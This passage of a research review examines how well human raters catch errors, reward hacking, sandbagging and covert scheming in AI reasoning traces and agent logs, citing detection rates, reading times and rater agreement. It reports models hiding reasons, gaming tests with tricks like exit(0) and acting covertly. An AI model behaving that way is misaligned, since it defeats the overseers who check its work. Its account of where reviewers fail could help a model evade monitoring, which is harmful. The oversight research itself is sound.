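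Participants seem to have taken a helpful trace as a sign of a correct answer. When they rated the trace as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time. Their feeling of understanding was also an unreliable guide to how the AI reached its answer. They rated 83% of the after-the-fact arguments as helpful, compared with 57% of the raw traces, although a different model had written those arguments.

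### Which mistakes people miss

Palod's participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a subject that needs no expertise. Each of its 800 participants saw one everyday scenario with an image, a model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers started from clean reasoning and planted one kind of error in most of it. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

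| Error in the reasoning | Share of people who flagged an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Omissions are harder to catch than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to think of what should have been there. Some participants may also have considered the missing step too obvious to mention, which would make the 39.4% an underestimate. Omissions matter because they're common. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check unedited reasoning from six models, including its own, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the samples.

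If 20 of 1,000 traces contained a contradiction, readers with these rates would correctly flag about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 150 of the other traces. Professional raters might well be more careful than people who see a single example, but they'd have to be much more careful before most of their flags were correct.

People also flagged errors more often when the reasoning had neutral wording (47% of cases) than when it used phrases like "it is evident that" (40.5%). Tone hardly affected their trust in the system or their agreement with the verdict. Participants who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as those who read reasoning with no planted error, and people who agreed with a verdict were somewhat less likely to flag a mistake. The study can't show that agreement made them less attentive. If it did, raters would be especially likely to miss reward hacking,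 since the result of a successful hack looks good.

These passages were short, but real traces can run to a hundred steps or more. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users read an example trace that contained errors and described their difficulties in an online survey. Many found the trace too long, repetitive and badly structured to form a clear picture of the argument. Several couldn't connect conclusions to premises when the model went back and corrected itself. The survey is useful for describing what goes wrong, but nine responses can't show how much accuracy people lose.

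Chen and colleagues also built a tool that marks suspicious sentences and draws lines between each conclusion and its premises, then interviewed 16 people who had tried it. One of them used it to follow a baseball statistic through a trace. The model first recalled the figure with the words "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established in later steps. A reader who skims to the end of a long trace could see only the confident version. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study had no comparison group using plain text.

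Quick readers probably do even worse. In *DecepChain*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 people 30 seconds per reply and told them not to check the steps. They trusted misleading reasoning almost as often as benign reasoning.

### When the evidence isn't in the text

Even a perfect reader can't find what a trace leaves out. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and valid if its steps are correct and lead to the answer. For example, a student who copies an answer and then writes a correct proof of it has produced valid but unfaithful reasoning.

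There's good evidence that reasoning text affects what models do. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning. In one version, the sentence was a resolution to leave out Einstein because he was human and the writer hated humans. The models included the expected name in over 99% of lists without an insertion, but in only 8% to 26% with insertions of this extreme kind, depending on the model.

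The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. The models mentioned the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of their answers, and otherwise gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. When the inserted reason was milder, they mentioned it in 14% to 71% of answers. A rater who saw only the list and the later explanation would have no reason to suspect the hateful sentence, which is obvious in the original trace. So this experiment supports showing raters the trace, at least when it contains the real reason.

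In a case study, Hao and colleagues put the same instruction in the user's prompt instead of the model's reasoning, and the model attributed the omission to the user's request. When the instruction was in the reasoning, the model treated the omission as its own decision but still gave an unrelated explanation. Because the researchers wrote the inserted sentence, the experiment can't show how often models hide reasons they produce themselves.

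Sometimes the reasoning text doesn't mention the misconduct at all. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares four small models, whose reasoning an AI judge labeled after confirmed reward hacks. Two Qwen models acknowledged the hack in about 70% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 0.4% and Gemma-3-12B never did. A rater who had learned to look for open admissions in Qwen's traces would find almost none in the other two models' traces.

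*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes a detector for cases where a model exploits a loophole in a math or coding task without stating the intention in its reasoning. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five agents in 400 scenarios that gave them an opportunity to pursue a hidden goal. Some agents acted covertly with no sign of it in their reasoning. In other cases, especially when the scenario put the agent under pressure, the reasoning contained a scheme that the agent never carried out. A rater who treats the trace as a record of what the agent did can therefore miss covert actions or report actions that never happened.

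Reasoning text can also mislead readers about when the model settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) decoded the internal state of nine open models at each step to estimate the probability they gave to the correct answer. They counted a model as committed when this probability was above 30%, then checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. The internal state and the text matched on 61.9% of steps on average, but the match rate varied widely between tasks. It was 91% for one model on a logic benchmark and 4% for another on a planning benchmark.

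In 58% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues classified, the model's internal estimate had stopped changing while it was still writing out reasoning. Replacing the text of such steps left the accuracy of the final answers essentially unchanged. Writing out these steps needn't be dishonest, since a person who sees an answer at once may still write out the working. But a rater who reads twenty sentences weighing two options might think the model was still deciding when it had already settled on one.

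A correct answer doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial math problems where software can check every step. On problems of lengths seen in training, correct answers almost always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check on format and arithmetic.

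In an example from the paper, the model has to add the counts of two kinds of organ to find the number of organs in a manatee. A trace with such an error could instead add one of those counts to the number of manatees in a salt marsh. The total would still be right, because that number and the omitted organ count are both 21 in this problem. A rater who checked only the arithmetic would pass the trace. To catch the error, the rater would have to look up what each letter in the equation stood for.

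Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces that belonged to different problems. These models still answered 82% of familiar-length problems correctly, mostly the short ones, without producing a single valid trace. These results don't measure faithfulness, because a model can compute something correctly and write it down badly, and the models were tiny by current standards. But they do show that a correct answer isn't sufficient reason to trust the reasoning.

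### Reading for misconduct

It's unclear how far these results apply to raters looking for bad behavior. An explicit statement of intent may be much easier to catch than a false step in a physics derivation. METR's edited sandbagging traces included the sentence "I want to sabotage this task", which a rater can recognize as a problem without knowing any chemistry or tracing any dependencies. Park's results are consistent with this, since people did best when they had a specific sentence to object to. By the same reasoning, people might usually miss a motive that the model never states, because it would be like an omission.

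A rater who finds a suspicious sentence still has to judge cause and effect. If a model seems to dismiss a thought about protecting itself from training but then acts in line with it, whether the run counts as misconduct depends on whether the thought influenced the answer. Levy and colleagues asked participants a similar question about grade-school math, and the participants barely beat chance.

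A brief search found no experiment designed to measure how well people catch deception or reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. The nearest result is in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave online participants transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. On 64 test items, individual answers were right 43.8% of the time, majority votes 42.2%, and GPT-5-mini's answers 57.8%.

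In the same study, majority votes were right 73% and 83% of the time on two other deception datasets, which suggests that people aren't simply bad at detecting deception. The SHADE-Arena transcripts may be harder because they involve technical work and the participants came from a general recruitment site. Splitting the questions into smaller parts didn't help on any of the three datasets. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts concerned the conversation's topic instead of whether the AI was being deceptive. The experiment didn't vary whether people could see an agent's reasoning, so it can't isolate what the reasoning adds.

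SHADE-Arena used better-qualified readers. According to *Think Fast* (2026), they had a coding background and experience reviewing AI output, and three of them scored each transcript. The paper uses their reading times to estimate that the monitoring tasks take between 50 and 267 minutes.

In other studies, people read reasoning for signs of misconduct, but their labels are used to check an AI judge. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, one human annotator read the reasoning from 150 confirmed reward hacks without seeing the AI labels, and judged 24% of it deceptive. GPT-5.5 agreed with the annotator in 87.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.70. Ruan and colleagues used human labels the same way to validate their scheming monitor, as did Prasad and colleagues with labels for whole runs. These studies show that an AI judge can often match a person's labels,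 but they can't show how often the person is wrong. Since all 150 of the annotator's cases were hacks, those labels can't show how often a reader would wrongly accuse a model that had not hacked.

Two people may disagree about the same text. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), annotators read conversations between AI agents, spending 10 to 40 minutes on each, and answered yes-or-no questions about the kinds of influence in them. On the 53 conversations that two people read, their answers matched 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. They also judged whether an AI scorer had correctly labeled particular passages as persuasion, coercion or false claims. They agreed on 76% of these judgments, but kappa was only 0.14, because two people who said yes and no at the same rates, but at random, would have agreed about 72% of the time.

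## How people check a log of actions

An action log is in one way easier to check than a reasoning trace, because the reader only has to see whether a command ran, not guess whether the model meant it. But a log is long and mostly routine, so the reader has to decide where to look. Studies of how people do this have mostly used ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong price or a bug, rather than reward hacking.

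### Small errors in a long record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with twelve participants each. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and all the participants were employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before. They checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Next to the browser, Magentic-UI displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The agent writes much of this text itself, so the text can be wrong in ways that a log recorded by software can't.

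In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Some attempts ran out of time or hit technical errors. Among the completed attempts, one of nine had the wrong result when the task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and five of ten did when it was to list a website's appetizers with tuna. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

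The usual cause was the youth price, which the agent couldn't find and estimated in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got to the correct answer. The one failed pizza order shows the danger of relying on the agent's text. The participant, who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, read in the log that all three items were in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

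The figure of ten out of twelve counts the joint result of a person and an agent, not how often people missed a problem. Some people saw a problem but couldn't fix it, and others saw one and let it go. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, said that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Raters who are paid to report problems might be less likely to let one go, but they would still have to notice the estimated price.

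### Why a reasonable process reassures people

In the second study, which was closer to a rater's job, participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the output was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. Eight of the twelve had also taken part in the first study. The researchers designed three kinds of summary, wrote one by hand for each run, and kept the full trace available next to it. One kind was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text whose phrases linked to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

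| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Correct outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The gap between 39% and 65% is large, but it reflects 9 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each kind of summary was also tested on its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People who got the list spent about two minutes longer and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart, so some of the list's advantage could come from the extra reading.

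Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Six said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

This is a natural inference, but a weak one, because a wrong run often has the same outline as a right one. In both, the agent opens the aquarium's website, looks up the prices and does the subtraction. How much a reasonable-looking process should reassure a reader depends on how much more common it is among right runs than among wrong ones:

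$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{reasonable})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{reasonable})} = \frac{P(\text{reasonable} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{reasonable} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

As an invented example, suppose that half of all runs produce a correct output, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of those runs and 85% of the others. The first fraction on the right-hand side is then 1.12, so seeing a reasonable process should raise a reader's confidence that the output is correct from 50% to only about 53%. Participants behaved as though it were much stronger evidence than this.

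Looking at the process did help when a whole step was missing. One participant caught an error because the task required a review by someone with a child, and none of the agent's steps checked for that. An outline can reveal a missing step, but it doesn't show whether the agent carried out a step badly. It would also hide many reward hacks. An agent that copies a fix from a later version of a project still reads the repository, edits a file and runs the tests, as an honest agent does.

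Some participants also trusted wrong answers because the display contained evidence. One wrote that the display showed support for "all the criteria that I can think of", but readers can't look for evidence on criteria they haven't thought of.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with this display and four with a copy of the original display. Half of the outputs were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks, which makes this the strongest of the three designs. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per output and could use the web freely.

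People were right in 35 of 48 judgments (73%) with the old display and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either display, but rejected two correct outputs with the old one and none with the new one. So the new display didn't improve the detection rate, which matters most when the aim is to find bad runs.

The new display may have saved time. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one, but there were so few cases that the 95% confidence interval for this effect includes zero. Among people who missed an error, average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one, and the interval for this difference only just excludes zero. If a developer used raters' confidence to choose which runs to recheck, a display like this could make runs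 with missed errors less likely to be chosen.

Each requirement in the display carried a green check, a yellow question mark or a red X. The researchers assigned these marks from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check if the agent had described it as done, even when it wasn't. They did this deliberately, because an automatic version of the display could make the same mistake. They suggest that the false checks may have made people more confident, which is a plausible explanation.

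People also tended to check whatever was easiest. Many verified the arithmetic or compared the screenshots with the text, and missed an error in another part of the run. One participant said he could confirm particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search had been complete. Park and colleagues found that readers of reasoning text had the most trouble with omissions, and a log doesn't make omissions much easier to see.

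### Errors that announce themselves

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) got much better results with VibeTrace, a visual display they built and describe in *From Watching to Steering*. It draws a coding agent's run as a graph. Each action is a node with an icon for its type, longer actions get larger nodes, and failed actions are red. In a test, 20 people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Each question was about an excerpt from a real session, and everyone saw five excerpts as graphs and five as plain logs.

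Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the graphs and 76% with the logs. They took 44 seconds per question with the graphs and 100 with the logs. Each person answered five questions per format, so the accuracy gain is about one more correct answer per person, and the speed gain is more convincing.

These results don't really conflict with the Microsoft ones, since these participants had easier questions. The questions were multiple-choice, so participants knew what to look for and had the answer among the options. The Microsoft participants had to decide whether anything was wrong, and then find it in a full run. The red nodes must also help when the question is about an error that the software detected. In one of the paper's examples, a user found three red nodes: a search tool had hit its rate limit, a command was too long, and the agent had called a tool it didn't have.

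Reward hacks rarely fail in this sense. The `exit(0)` trick in OpenAI's experiments ended the program with the code that normally signals success. A graph like this would presumably show both that trick and a command that edits a forbidden file as ordinary actions. VibeTrace might still help raters find such a command faster, but the test doesn't show that it would help them recognize it as a reward hack.

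In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how much a visible failure matters by having 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining third, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect, so it broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They judged code, not an action log, but code with a silent defect resembles a reward hack in that it passes its test.

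People easily identified the faults that came with a visible failure. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results support hiring trajectory reviewers with years of engineering experience, as some companies do, but even the advanced programmers left 43% of the silent defects unfixed.

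After a visible failure, people caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the catch rate for all silent defects after a visible failure was about the same as before one. If the effect is real, though, one good run would undo most of the added caution. That is worrying for raters, who might read dozens of clean runs between two bad ones.

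### Watching an agent and reviewing it afterwards

Many studies of oversight are about people who watch an agent while it works. One of them, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is cited in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's paper on agents' reports. In this study, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies didn't make people correspondingly better at stepping in when a problematic action appeared on the screen.

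A rater who reads a finished run can't prevent a bad action and can only recognize it in the log. The choice of strategy affected people's success at recognition less reliably than it affected prevention. Interviews suggested that participants stepped in when a moment seemed to call for judgment, but in a log most such moments look like any other line. In METR's example, an agent linked to the original model instead of training a new one, which took a single file command.

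*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports on people who supervised an agent on websites that manipulate users, for instance with defaults that users wouldn't choose for themselves. The supervisors concentrated on the route the agent took and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Supervision still made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected.

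A rater can reread a log, so the speed of the screen isn't a problem, but the narrowed attention probably is. A log contains only what the agent looked at and did, so a file it should have opened but didn't leaves no entry. A participant in the second Microsoft study similarly complained that citations lead the reader along the agent's own path, which the reader can check only against the sources the agent used.

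Reviewing a run afterwards is only one of the four kinds of oversight that Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) found when they interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also describes developers setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, and watching it work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarize the same interviews as showing that developers mostly use spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners reported skipping or giving up on an agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or contained too much information. One of them felt that following it too closely would turn a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

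Experts who tried VibeTrace on their own machines also read selectively. They usually started with the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part of the run, and looked at details only there. This is sensible for someone who wants working software and has a specific question, but it is less suitable for finding a hack, since the rater may have no reason to open the part of the log that contains it. Experienced engineers hired as raters may read logs the same way.

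### What agreement between raters measures

People who label whole runs for benchmarks often agree closely with each other, which seems inconsistent with all these missed errors. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had three software engineers review synthetic coding runs for the AI evaluation company Patronus AI. A Claude model wrote the runs, some with a reward hack and some without. The engineers judged whether each run contained a hack, which of 54 kinds it was, and how realistic the run was. The paper reports an overall kappa of 0.82, but its detailed breakdown gives that figure for the type of hack and 0.78 for whether there was a hack.

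In terms of the observed agreement $p_o$ and the chance agreement $p_e$, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act safely in long tasks that use many software tools. Two annotators independently read 216 complete runs and labeled each as safe, unsafe or failed for technical reasons. They gave the same label to 210 runs, or 97.2%. The paper reports only this raw agreement. The benchmark's overall results for the three models involved suggest that about a third of the runs were safe. If so, and if failed runs were rare, chance agreement would be about 56% and kappa about 0.94.

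Numbers like these would be good evidence of accuracy if raters made their mistakes independently. Suppose each rater gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 97.2% would then mean that each rater was right about 98.6% of the time (or wrong that often, which nobody would believe).

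People who read the same run tend to make the same mistakes, so two raters can agree and both be wrong. In Microsoft's second study, six of the twelve people said they accepted a wrong answer because the process was reasonable. In an extreme hypothetical case, 20 of 100 runs contain hacks, and two raters both flag only the 10 obvious ones. Their kappa would be 1, meaning perfect agreement, but their detection rate would be 50%.

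For every run, the LPS-Bench annotators also had a specific criterion for safe behavior. In one case, a user asks an agent to book theater tickets for "the product leads", log in with the office credentials and pay with the card used last time. The criterion requires the agent to notice, before it tries to book, that nobody has defined who the product leads are and that there are several sets of office credentials. With this criterion, an annotator only has to check whether the agent stopped to ask. Without it, an annotator could easily see an agent as efficient if it found a login, picked one of three saved cards and got the tickets.

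The engineers at Patronus AI had a list of hack types and were asked whether a hack was present. In the final dataset, 268 of 517 runs contain one. Raters doing general quality work might have no such list and would probably see far fewer hacks. Agreement drops when the categories are looser, as it did among the annotators in *Inter-Agent Influence*.

In a Microsoft study of automatic verifiers for computer-use agents, human raters agreed less on whether the agent's process was sound than on whether the outcome was right. This is to be expected, because judging the process means weighing many steps, some of them flawed but harmless, while an outcome is a single state of the world. Evasion of instructions and many reward hacks are faults in the process, so agreement on outcomes is weak evidence that raters would agree on these faults.

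Both benchmarks set difficult cases aside. LPS-Bench tested an AI judge against its human labels but left out the six runs on which the annotators disagreed. Deshpande and colleagues removed the runs that their engineers rejected, about 19% of those reviewed. Rejections were more common for subjective categories, such as hacks that manipulate how a program runs. Removing these runs makes the dataset cleaner, but it could also hide hacks that people miss. The model had instructions to write a particular hack into a run, and an engineer who didn't see the hack may have rejected the run as a bad example.

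Deshpande and colleagues could partly settle this by publishing how often the engineers, before any filtering, found the hack that the model had been told to write. The benchmark currently treats the human labels as correct, so it can't reveal an error that the engineers shared.

### Testing ordinary raters fairly

A fair test would need an answer key that doesn't come from people reading the runs. This is possible for some hacks. OpenAI's researchers could find `exit(0)` with a text search, and Prasad and colleagues had held-out data that exposed programs with inflated scores. Each method covers only certain hacks, so a test would have to combine several. Sandbagging is harder to test because METR got most of its examples by instructing a model to sandbag, and real cases may look different.

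The raters should be people who do this work for pay, using their usual instructions and tools. They shouldn't know which kind of misconduct to expect, or that about half of the runs are bad. To measure what each layer adds, the researchers would randomly assign raters to see the final message alone, the message and the action log, or the message, log and reasoning trace. All three groups would need to judge the same runs, and no rater should see a run twice. It would also help to record which parts of the log raters opened, because a rater who never reached the relevant command needs a different remedy from one who read it and thought it was fine.

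Such a test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

judgments of bad runs. For a rise from 50% to 65%, this is about 166. Microsoft's third study had 24 per display. If 5% of the runs were bad, each group would have to read about 3,300 runs to come across 166 bad ones, and three groups would read about 10,000. Because each rater judges many runs, and some raters are much better than others, the real requirement would be higher still.

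Researchers could cut the cost by making bad runs more common, but this would make raters look better than they are if, as Dissanayake's participants suggest, people are more alert just after seeing a failure. A company that already pays for trajectory review could more cheaply mix runs with known hacks into the normal queue, at a realistic rate, and count how many its raters flag. It would also have to count the clean runs they flag, since a rater who marks everything as suspicious would catch every hack.

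## What trace length and time limits do to detection

Careful reviewers take between ten and forty minutes to read through an agent run once. Contractors who describe their time limits often mention five minutes per task, though none of them was describing a job reading agent runs. A reward hack may be a single command in a long log, so a rater who runs out of time may never reach it.

### How long careful review takes

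*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of 148 runs from Patronus AI, had the longest annotation time. Annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging went through each run step by step and recorded the location, type, evidence and severity of every error they found. They found 841 errors, an average of about 5.7 per run.

In TRAIL, an annotator took about 30 minutes for a web-research run and 40 for a coding run. Four rounds of checking added about 20 minutes each, which brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites TRAIL for the claim that coding runs take people about two hours to annotate, but that figure includes all four rounds of checking.

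The annotators can't have read a full run, even in 30 minutes. The research runs average about 287,000 tokens and the coding runs about 617,000, and a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. Finishing a research run in half an hour would mean reading about 7,000 words a minute. These counts are for raw log files, which probably contain a lot of formatting that a person can ignore. The annotators also didn't check facts outside the run, which would have taken longer.

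Pisupati and colleagues gave people the easier job of checking suspected errors that AI judges had already flagged. Three data scientists with more than ten years' experience decided whether each flag was right, and they rejected 287 of 1,131. This took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-analysis run. The reviewers never checked runs without flags, so these times leave out most of the work of finding an error that nobody has pointed out.

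In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students judged each of 1,128 agent runs, deciding only whether the agent had completed its task. The agents operated computers and phones for up to 100 steps, with a screenshot at each step. Two senior reviewers settled the 282 runs on which the students disagreed, and the same kind of review covered 373 candidates for a harder subset. The judging and review took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 minutes per run.

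The time for a single judgment was much shorter. If the students had used all 800 hours, each judgment would have taken 14 minutes. If the senior reviewers worked in pairs throughout and took as long over a run as the students did, the average is

$$\frac{800 \times 60}{3 \times 1128 + 2 \times 282 + 2 \times 373} \approx 10 \text{ minutes}$$

| Dataset | What the reader had to do | One reading | All readings of a run |
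|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | Find and describe every error | 30–40 minutes | 110–120 minutes |
| Counsel | Check errors that a model had flagged | 20–30 minutes | Usually one reading |
| OSReward | Decide whether the task succeeded | 10–14 minutes | About 43 minutes |

The tasks differ too much for these numbers to estimate the same thing. Someone checking a flag knows where to start. Someone judging an outcome can often stop once they find decisive evidence, though Sun and colleagues asked their students to read everything. Someone looking for reward hacking doesn't know where to start, and has to go through the whole run to be confident that it's clean. Clean runs therefore take the longest, and they're probably the majority.

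*MAADBench* (2026) reports that labeling another 184 runs took 84.3 person-hours, or about 27.5 minutes per run. *Think Fast* estimates that the monitoring tasks in SHADE-Arena, still the closest match to looking for misconduct, take between 50 and 267 minutes.

Long reviews don't remove human error either. In TRAIL, reviewers changed the labels on about 5% of the steps they rechecked, which suggests careful work, but *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes remaining labels where the annotator's explanation contradicts the text it refers to. In OSReward, the three students disagreed on a quarter of the runs, and the later review of difficult cases found 18 wrong verdicts.

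Readers of long runs also disagree about where things went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that caused each run to fail. They knew that the run had failed and had AI-written summaries to help them navigate it. When two students read the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Some failures may have had no single cause, so the disagreement rate isn't an error rate. Still, this much disagreement makes it unlikely that a rater with a few minutes would reliably find the decisive step.

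### The time that paid raters get

The best evidence on time limits is Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least once in a while, and 33% did so frequently every week.

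The interviews describe workers losing pay when they exceed time limits. A worker at the contractor Telus had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long, and was paid for only five minutes if the check took ten. A former Outlier worker described projects with a five-minute average for reading, grading and commenting on essay-length material. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker got nothing for it. In another case, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and weren't paid if it didn't.

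In a similar case, a contractor told Bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed per task soon after she started and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

These accounts cover videos, fact-checking, essay-length texts, attempts to break a model, and unspecified work, but none is about trajectory review. A union's survey may also attract workers with complaints. Engineers who review agent runs for an hourly wage could have much looser time limits, and their employers have an obvious reason not to rush them. But no one seems to have published their actual limits.

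The pay rule matters as much as the limit. If a platform pays an hourly wage *w* for at most *T* minutes, someone who takes a longer time *t* earns

$$w_{\text{actual}} = w \times \frac{T}{t}$$

At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a rater who was paid for ten minutes but spent 30 on a run would earn $5 an hour. The developer would benefit from the extra 20 minutes of unpaid work. A flat fee per run also penalizes slow reading, even without a time limit. TRAIL's annotators got $12.66 per run, or about $19 to $25 an hour at their usual speed, and one who finished in half the time would have doubled that hourly rate. This doesn't prove that they hurried, but flat fees and fixed time allowances are poor ways to buy thorough reading.

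### A simple model of partial reading

The model below is an illustration, with assumed numbers, of how length and time combine. A rater reads *v* words a minute for *T* minutes, in a run of *L* words. The share of the run that the rater covers is

$$c = \frac{vT}{L}$$

as long as this is no more than 1. Suppose that one passage gives the misconduct away, that it is equally likely to be anywhere, and that a rater who reads it recognizes it with probability *r*. The chance of catching the misconduct is then *cr*. If there are *m* such passages and the rater finds each one independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is

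$$P = 1 - (1 - cr)^m$$

At 238 words a minute, which is reasonable for ordinary nonfiction but optimistic for a log, a rater covers 2,380 words in ten minutes. With *r* at 0.8, this gives the following results.

| Length of run | Share covered | Detection, one passage | Detection, three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 words | 48% | 38% | 76% |
| 10,000 words | 24% | 19% | 47% |
| 50,000 words | 5% | 4% | 11% |
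| 167,000 words | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The last row is close to a real case. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a set of 169 research runs that contain reward hacking. The hacks occurred naturally in 41 runs, and the researchers inserted them in the rest. The median run is over a million characters long, or roughly 167,000 words, and has 264 commands. The median number of hacking commands is one. Reading such a run in full would take nearly 12 hours.

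Some runs are far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one in which an agent and its helpers generated 13 million tokens while trying to write a machine learning paper. At the same reading speed, a rater would need about 17 working weeks to read it all. The helper agents produced 89% of the text, but reading only the main agent's share would still take about 75 hours. Pilditch and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that reviewers' time can't grow in proportion to the volume of text.

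A fixed time limit probably also reduces coverage most for failed runs, which are the ones raters most need to check. In OSReward, failed runs were markedly longer than successful ones. If bad runs are typically twice as long as good ones, estimating detection from the average length of all runs will overstate it.

#### Recognizing the evidence

A recognition rate (*r*) of 80% is generous. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people located the faulty step 66.1% of the time in plain reasoning text and 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest. If *r* is 0.44 instead of 0.80, detection in the 10,000-word run falls from 19% to 10% for one passage and from 47% to 28% for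 three.

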